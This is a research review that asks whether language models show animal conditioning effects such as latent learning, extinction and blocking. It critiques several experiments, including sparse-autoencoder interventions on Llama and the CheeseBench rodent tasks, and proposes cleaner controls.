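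These are small models playing button games, and Schulz trained only parts of the last four of 28 layers, about 38 million parameters. Each copy had just 64 updates without control, which may be too few to do damage. Studies he cites found that networks lose the ability to learn after long training on targets that keep changing. Apart from the 0.9 and 0.1 in the first experiment, he compared only rewards that always depend on the answers with rewards that never do. He expects a partly random grader to fall in between, and proposes reassigning a growing share of rewards at random to see whether later learning slows.

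An earlier yoked experiment with agents kept reward dependent on the actions but removed the learner's choice of them. Ostrovski and colleagues, as Schulz describes, trained a passive agent on the stream of experience that an active agent had produced. The passive agent failed to learn the task, even though it saw everything from which the active agent had learned it. In Schulz's second experiment neither copy chose its answers, so choosing can't explain the difference between them.

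### Exploring without reward

An experimenter can also leave reward out for a while and introduce it later. In experiments by Blodgett and Tolman, rats wandered through a maze without finding food. When food appeared, their performance improved abruptly, so they must have learned the layout earlier without showing it. Tolman called this latent learning.

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, claim to have found latent learning in language models too. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and on tasks that involve operating a computer or phone. The models first trained on their own ungraded answers, then with GRPO and rewards for correct answers.

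During the first phase, average scores on six mathematics tests rose by 2.4 to 12.9 percentage points, depending on the model. After the second phase, the models scored 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than models trained with rewards throughout. These last differences are small, and each score comes from the training checkpoint with the best average on the tests, which can make chance variation look like a gain. The two-phase models may also have had more training in total.

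A larger problem is that the training "without reward" still reinforced whatever the model wrote, whereas nobody pushed Tolman's rats to repeat the turns they had just taken. Under ordinary GRPO, answers that all earn nothing produce no update. Xiong and colleagues instead set the advantage, the term that compares an answer's reward with the average, to 1 for every answer, as if every answer had earned a reward and there were no baseline.

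The training formula may even contain a hidden reward for short answers, because it divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. Before the limits on update size take effect, the average update is the same as that of a policy-gradient learner that earns a reward of 1/length for each answer. This follows from the formula, but the paper doesn't test whether it explains any of the improvement. Some of the gain might also come from how the model presents its answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model began with 23% on a set of school mathematics problems, well below the 45.6% of its 3-billion-parameter relative, and rose to 64.4% without any feedback on its answers, so its initial score probably understated how much mathematics it knew.

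Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that performance can't get worse in the first phase. But they assume that the answers the model favors more than its original version did are the better ones, which is close to what they want to show. The proof also allows zero improvement at the start of training, when the model and its original version are identical.

The models also differ from the rats because they scored higher before any reward arrived, whereas latent learning stays hidden until there is a reason to use it. To separate exploration from the other explanations, the experiment would need one group rewarded only for short answers and another rewarded at random, with both then going through the same second phase.

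## Testing whether agents and animals show an effect for the same reason

The latent-learning scores of Xiong and colleagues aren't enough to show which of several possible causes produced them. Matching curves aren't enough to identify a cause either. Renewal can occur because the room counts as a cue or because the agent has a replay memory. Blocking can result from a shared prediction error or from a policy that is already near its ceiling. If two learning rules each predict a result with 90% probability, observing that result doesn't change the odds between them.

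A stricter standard requires the same changes to abolish, weaken or reverse the effect in both the agent and the animal. Walther and colleagues came close to meeting this standard when they cut their agents' replay memory and renewal disappeared. If an agent learns by updating its weights, the experimenter can make such changes in the code and use identical copies as controls. A language model that learns from its prompt is harder to test, because nobody specified its learning rule and its training text probably included descriptions of the animal experiments.

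### Three explanations for one curve

Suppose a language model reads a record of lever presses, most of them rewarded. When the rewards stop, it gradually presses less. It may be keeping an estimate of the reward and lowering it after each unrewarded press. It may instead be continuing a pattern in the text, without treating the rewards as rewards. Or it may recognise an extinction experiment and imitate what textbooks say a rat does.

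Updating and pattern continuation can give identical numbers. Let V be the delta rule's estimate of reward, and let H be a tally of how often the record shows a press, which changes in the same way:

H ← H + α(c − H),

where c is 1 if the record shows a press and 0 if it doesn't. If every press earned 1 and holding back earned nothing, the reward equals c on every trial. V and H are then the same throughout, provided they started out equal. They separate when presses stop paying. With α = 0.2, five unrewarded presses lower V from 1 to 0.33 but leave H at 1. A model that averaged the two would stand at 0.66, so a habit of repeating earlier lines could look like a reward memory that resists extinction.

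The table shows what each explanation predicts for five changes to the prompt. These predictions are derived, not measured.

| Change to the prompt | Updating from reward | Continuing a pattern | Imitating textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up cues and reward words | Effect stays | Effect stays | Effect weakens |
| Reward word redefined as a loss | Choices reverse | Choices stay the same | No clear prediction |
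| Outcomes shuffled, choices left in place | Effect disappears | Effect stays | No clear prediction |
| Unusual trial numbers and reward rates | Size follows the learning rule | Size follows the repetitions | Right direction, unreliable size |
| Trials deleted, experiment named | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | Effect stays |

If the reward words are made up, the prompt must define them, for example by instructing the model to collect as many fenns as possible. Otherwise the model has no reason to prefer "fenn" to "dax". The experimenter can then instruct a second copy to avoid fenns and show it the same trials. Before drawing conclusions from a missing effect, the experimenter should check that the model can still learn which option gives the reward, since strange words might confuse it. Made-up words also don't hide the structure of the trials, so a model may still recognize twenty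 successes followed by a run of failures as extinction.

Shuffling only the outcomes is more informative than shuffling whole trials. Shuffling whole trials measures how much recent trials matter. With α = 0.2, ten rewarded and ten unrewarded trials leave V at 0.10 if the rewards come first and at 0.89 if they come last, while a learner that averages all the rewards equally ends at 0.5 either way. But a model that continues a pattern may also give recent lines more weight. Shuffling the outcomes while leaving the choices in place breaks the link between action and reward but preserves the pattern of actions.

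Textbooks usually give only the direction of an effect, so a test for imitation should measure something they don't cover. An experimenter could estimate α from how fast the model learns, then predict its behaviour on new schedules. With α = 0.2, V is 0.34 after five rewards and three omissions, and 0.31 after twelve rewards and five omissions. Textbooks are unlikely to rank those two histories. An even better test would use a case where the textbook result conflicts with the evidence in the prompt. If the prompt shows many levers whose odds never change, the best learner gives up sooner after partial reinforcement than after continuous reinforcement, as derived earlier. A model that still persisted for longer after partial reinforcement would be relying on something other than that evidence.

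Experimenters can also delete the individual trials but keep a running total in the prompt, such as "lever A: 14 rewards in 20 presses". This total lets a model estimate reward but leaves it almost no pattern to continue.

More than one explanation can apply to the same model. For example, the direction of an effect might come from textbooks and its timing from the record. Several of these changes would then each weaken the effect without eliminating it.

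### A confidence score that fell to zero

Updating and pattern continuation are competing explanations for the confidence scores reported in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026). Three small open models repeatedly called a software tool whose chance of failing varied between runs, from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10,000. In one condition, the prompt never asked the models to explain a failure, but Llama 3.1 8B still wrote 316 structured replies that included a confidence score out of 100. In several runs, the score fell in steps of ten from 100 to 0 and stayed there, while in others it remained at 100. Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B gave one score per run, always 100 and always on the second trial.

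Llama's numbers may have declined because it was losing confidence in the tool. It may also have been continuing the sequence it had already written, since 70 is a likely next number after 100, 90 and 80.

The shape of the decline fits continuation better. If the score reflects the tool's reliability, it should settle near the actual success rate, which was at least 80% in every run. Even if the tool failed every time, a delta-rule estimate would fall by smaller and smaller steps, not by ten points each time. But it isn't certain that the score was about the tool, and the behaviour after failures was mixed. Mao could measure recovery in seven runs. In five of them, confidence returned to within five points of its earlier level after one to six trials, and in the other two it never did.

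At the three lowest failure rates, no failures occurred in runs of 50 trials, so Mao built a second design that guaranteed one failure per run. Mao gave the model a note describing 1,000 to 10,000 earlier successes and replaced about half of the model's replies with prepared text. The decline no longer appeared in this design. Each run in the unprompted condition contained only one score, a 100 on the second trial.

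Mao considers this consistent with token continuation, because the prepared text interrupted the model's repeated use of its own confidence labels. But the result does not rule out belief updating. A learner with no initial view of the tool's reliability would estimate it at 1,001/1,003, or 99.8%, after 1,000 successes and one failure, so its confidence should hardly fall either. The runs also contained no later scores that could have revealed a change. The second design altered both the text and the evidence, and either change could have removed the decline.

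For a cleaner test, the experimenter could copy the model's state after each trial, ask the copy for a score, and then discard the copy, so that no score entered the original's context. If the scores still declined, the model could not be continuing a pattern in earlier scores. In the opposite test, the experimenter would write a falling series of scores into a run without failures and see whether the model continued the decline.

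Another condition suggests that some of Llama's scores were insensitive to the evidence. When the prompt stated each failure and required an immediate explanation, Llama's reported confidence was 0 in all 35 cases, whatever the failure rate. An estimate based on the whole record should have fallen less after a long series of successes.

Mao compares the tool's rare, unpredictable failures to a variable-ratio schedule, but notes that the two are alike in no other way. The models neither gained nor lost anything when the tool worked or failed, so the study doesn't test reinforcement.

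### A prediction error inside Llama

Researchers can also look for a learning rule inside the network and interfere with it. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 3 70B in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. In their first task, the model chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then chose again to earn points. It played 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven, and often found the best route.

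The researchers fitted three models to Llama's choices. Q-learning, the kind of value learning that Walther and colleagues' maze agent used, fitted best, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 (lower is better). A version that considered only immediate reward scored 2,864. The Q-learning fit is still loose, because its score corresponds to a typical probability of only 55% to 63% for the choices Llama made, compared with 50% by chance. The exact figure depends on whether the random episodes are counted.

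A third model, which repeated whatever Llama had chosen often in the past, scored 5,745, which is worse than chance. This is weak evidence against pattern continuation because the strength of the model's tendency to repeat was apparently fixed. With an adjustable strength, the model could always have matched chance by setting it to zero. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning model.

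The researchers searched the network's activity by training a sparse autoencoder for each of its 80 layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of a few features, in the hope that each feature stands for one thing. They looked for features that rose and fell with the temporal-difference error of the fitted Q-learning model. The best match, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58, so it accounted for about a third of the variation. This feature jumped when the rewards or the routes changed halfway through the game, as a prediction error should. Part of the match may come from tuning, because the researchers chose to average the error over the last four steps after finding that this fitted both the choices and the activity well.

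A correlation could be a by-product, so the researchers also set the feature to zero before each choice. Llama then earned fewer points, and its choices became less like those of Q-learning. Zeroing the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer did not make the choices less like those of Q-learning. Forcing the error feature to a strongly negative value made later features track values and errors less closely.

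These interventions show that the feature contributes to learning in this game, but not that it works as a prediction error. Removing a feature that only recorded whether the last outcome was good could also impair learning. The comparison feature may have played little part in the task, so a stronger control would remove an equally active feature that tracks reward but not error.

The second task provides better evidence against pattern continuation. Llama read the moves of Q-learning agents crossing a five-by-five grid and predicted each next move. It predicted the same moves better with the correct rewards than with random ones, so it couldn't have been relying on the moves alone. Swapping the rewards' plus and minus signs worsened its predictions less than deleting the rewards did. The goal can still be located from the swapped signs, so Llama may have used the rewards partly as labels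 for events. Zeroing four error-like features from different layers made its predictions markedly worse, while zeroing comparison features had little effect.

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 words, each with four neighbours, and predicted the next word. The highest possible accuracy was 25%, and Llama reached 24.3%. A feature in layer 64 tracked the errors that a temporal-difference learner would make in predicting upcoming words. Removing that feature lowered accuracy to 18.9%. Llama therefore seems to use similar signals for predictions that don't involve reward.

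Llama may still be imitating textbooks in a limited sense. The prompt for the first game introduced the model as "an optimal reinforcement learning agent", and its training text probably contained explanations of Q-learning. But if Llama computes errors from the rewards it receives, it is updating an estimate, wherever it learned the method. Repeating the game with a neutrally worded prompt would show whether Llama still computes these errors without the hint.

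None of the three tasks tested a conditioning effect such as blocking, but the same technique could test one if a suitable feature exists there. Suppose a noise already predicts the outcome, and the experimenter adds a light for eight trials while holding the error signal at 0.5. Under the delta rule with α = 0.2, the light's associative strength would rise by 0.1 per trial and reach 0.8, instead of staying close to 0. If the model showed blocking for another reason, such as rereading the prompt and inferring that the noise is enough to predict the outcome, holding the error signal at 0.5 should have much less effect.

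### A signal that is present but unused

A network can contain an error signal without producing the behaviour that the signal is supposed to explain. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, found an example in a language task without rewards. After reading "gave a book to her", people and language models become more likely to use that structure again instead of "gave her a book". The shift is larger when the verb rarely takes that structure, as expected if surprise drives learning.

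Zhou and colleagues averaged the activity that such sentences left in Llama-2-13B and added this average to the model's activity as it processed a new sentence without context. From layer 15 onwards, this reproduced the basic shift but not the larger shift for surprising combinations. However, the averaged activity contained something like an error signal, and editing it changed the model's preferences by graded amounts.

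Zhou and colleagues defined the error as b − s, where b is the verb's usual preference for the "to her" structure, and s is 1 if that structure appeared and 0 if the other one did. If b is 0.8, the error is −0.2 after the expected structure and 0.8 after the unexpected one. The error's sign depends on which structure appeared, so editing the error also partly edits the structure, an overlap they acknowledge. They used activity only from the verb, and another position might have preserved more of the learning process.

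Their result helps in judging the two kinds of intervention on Llama 3. Forcing a feature to a new value shows what the network can do with it, whereas removing the network's own signal tests whether normal behaviour depends on that signal. The removal experiments are therefore stronger evidence that Llama learns from errors.

An intervention may also have different effects at different points in the same context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers pushed a model's activity in a direction that made it answer "yes" to simple questions. On questions about chakras, the same push had one effect in an empty context and the opposite effect after a full conversation. A feature that supports learning early in a prompt may have a different role once rewards stop, so an experimenter would need to test it separately during extinction.

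### Associations without reward

In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) studied how a model's internal representations change when two items occur together. They repeatedly showed six open models a pair of tokens, then presented the first token and checked whether the model predicted the second. Accuracy reached 90% to 100%, then fell in two of the models, after 40 repetitions in Llama2-7b and 3,000 in Mistral-7b.

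A Hebbian rule predicts that paired items should become more alike. A rival theory from neuroscience predicts a U-shaped curve, in which moderately similar items become less alike while very similar and very different ones don't. Kolling and colleagues measured how similar the two paired tokens were in the last layer. While accuracy was still rising, no group of pairs reliably became less alike. After accuracy levelled off, pairs with a starting similarity of about 0.55 to 0.75 became less alike, which gave the U-shape.

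The right-hand side of the U depended on the choice of pairs. When Kolling and colleagues also controlled how much each pair resembled the rest of the vocabulary, very similar pairs with many close competitors moved apart as well, while those with few stayed roughly where they were.

The task can't separate association from pattern continuation, because the model can predict the second token by copying a repeated sequence. The last layer also prepares the model's prediction of the next token. As the model learns the sequence, its activity at the first token should increasingly predict the second, and vice versa. The representations of the two tokens could therefore move apart because the model predicts a different token after each. Kolling and colleagues looked at earlier layers only in preliminary analyses, and they did not alter the representations to see whether the model's predictions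 would change. Their result shows that activity can reorganise while accuracy stays level, but it doesn't identify the learning rule. The task also involved no reward, so the result isn't evidence about learning from reward.

### Scores that depend on the interface

All these tests assume that a model's score is stable enough to compare. Results from CheeseBench, the set of text-based rodent tasks that contains Bugaud's operant chamber, are a reason for caution. In the chamber, a learner that stored its action values in a table succeeded on 98% of trials, compared with 100% for the language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 90% for the rodent reference. These systems are very different, but scores so similar and so close to the maximum make them hard to distinguish.

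The prompt also instructed the language models to repeat what earned positive rewards and change what earned negative ones. Bugaud gave no hints about the levers, but this instruction is itself a simple learning rule, so a high score may partly reflect a model's ability to follow it.

The rodent value is an estimate from published learning curves, not a measurement from the same task. It describes how mice that received food for every lever press performed after they had learned. The benchmark tests whether an agent acquires a response. Its operant task doesn't compare reward schedules or stop the reward, so a high score isn't evidence about extinction or partial reinforcement.

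Changes to the interface alone moved the average score of the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B over all nine tasks between 20% and 57%. It scored 57.0% with one past step in its context and 26.7% with ten. Letting it choose 16 actions at a time instead of four lowered its score from 51.9% to 20.0%.

Some of this range is noise, because each condition was a single run with 15 trials per task. Four of the comparisons appear to include the same default settings, which scored 31.1%, 41.5%, 45.9% and 46.7%. If all trials were independent, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 6 points, so a gap of almost 16 points is surprisingly large. One likely reason is that trials within a run share a history, so a model that misunderstands the room at the start may fail many trials in a row.

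The scoring method can add to the problem. Bugaud tested each model with three ways of drawing the room and counted only the best result for each task. The proprietary models had ten trials per drawing. A model with a true success rate of 50% with all three drawings would score about 63% on average under this method, because the best of three noisy results tends to be too high.

Experimenters comparing schedules should therefore use the same interface for every schedule and treat each run, rather than each trial, as one observation. The four default scores have a standard deviation of about 7 points. If that is typical, detecting a 10-point difference between two schedules with 80% probability would take about eight runs of each. An experiment on a single task would probably need more runs, because one task's score varies more than an average over nine tasks.
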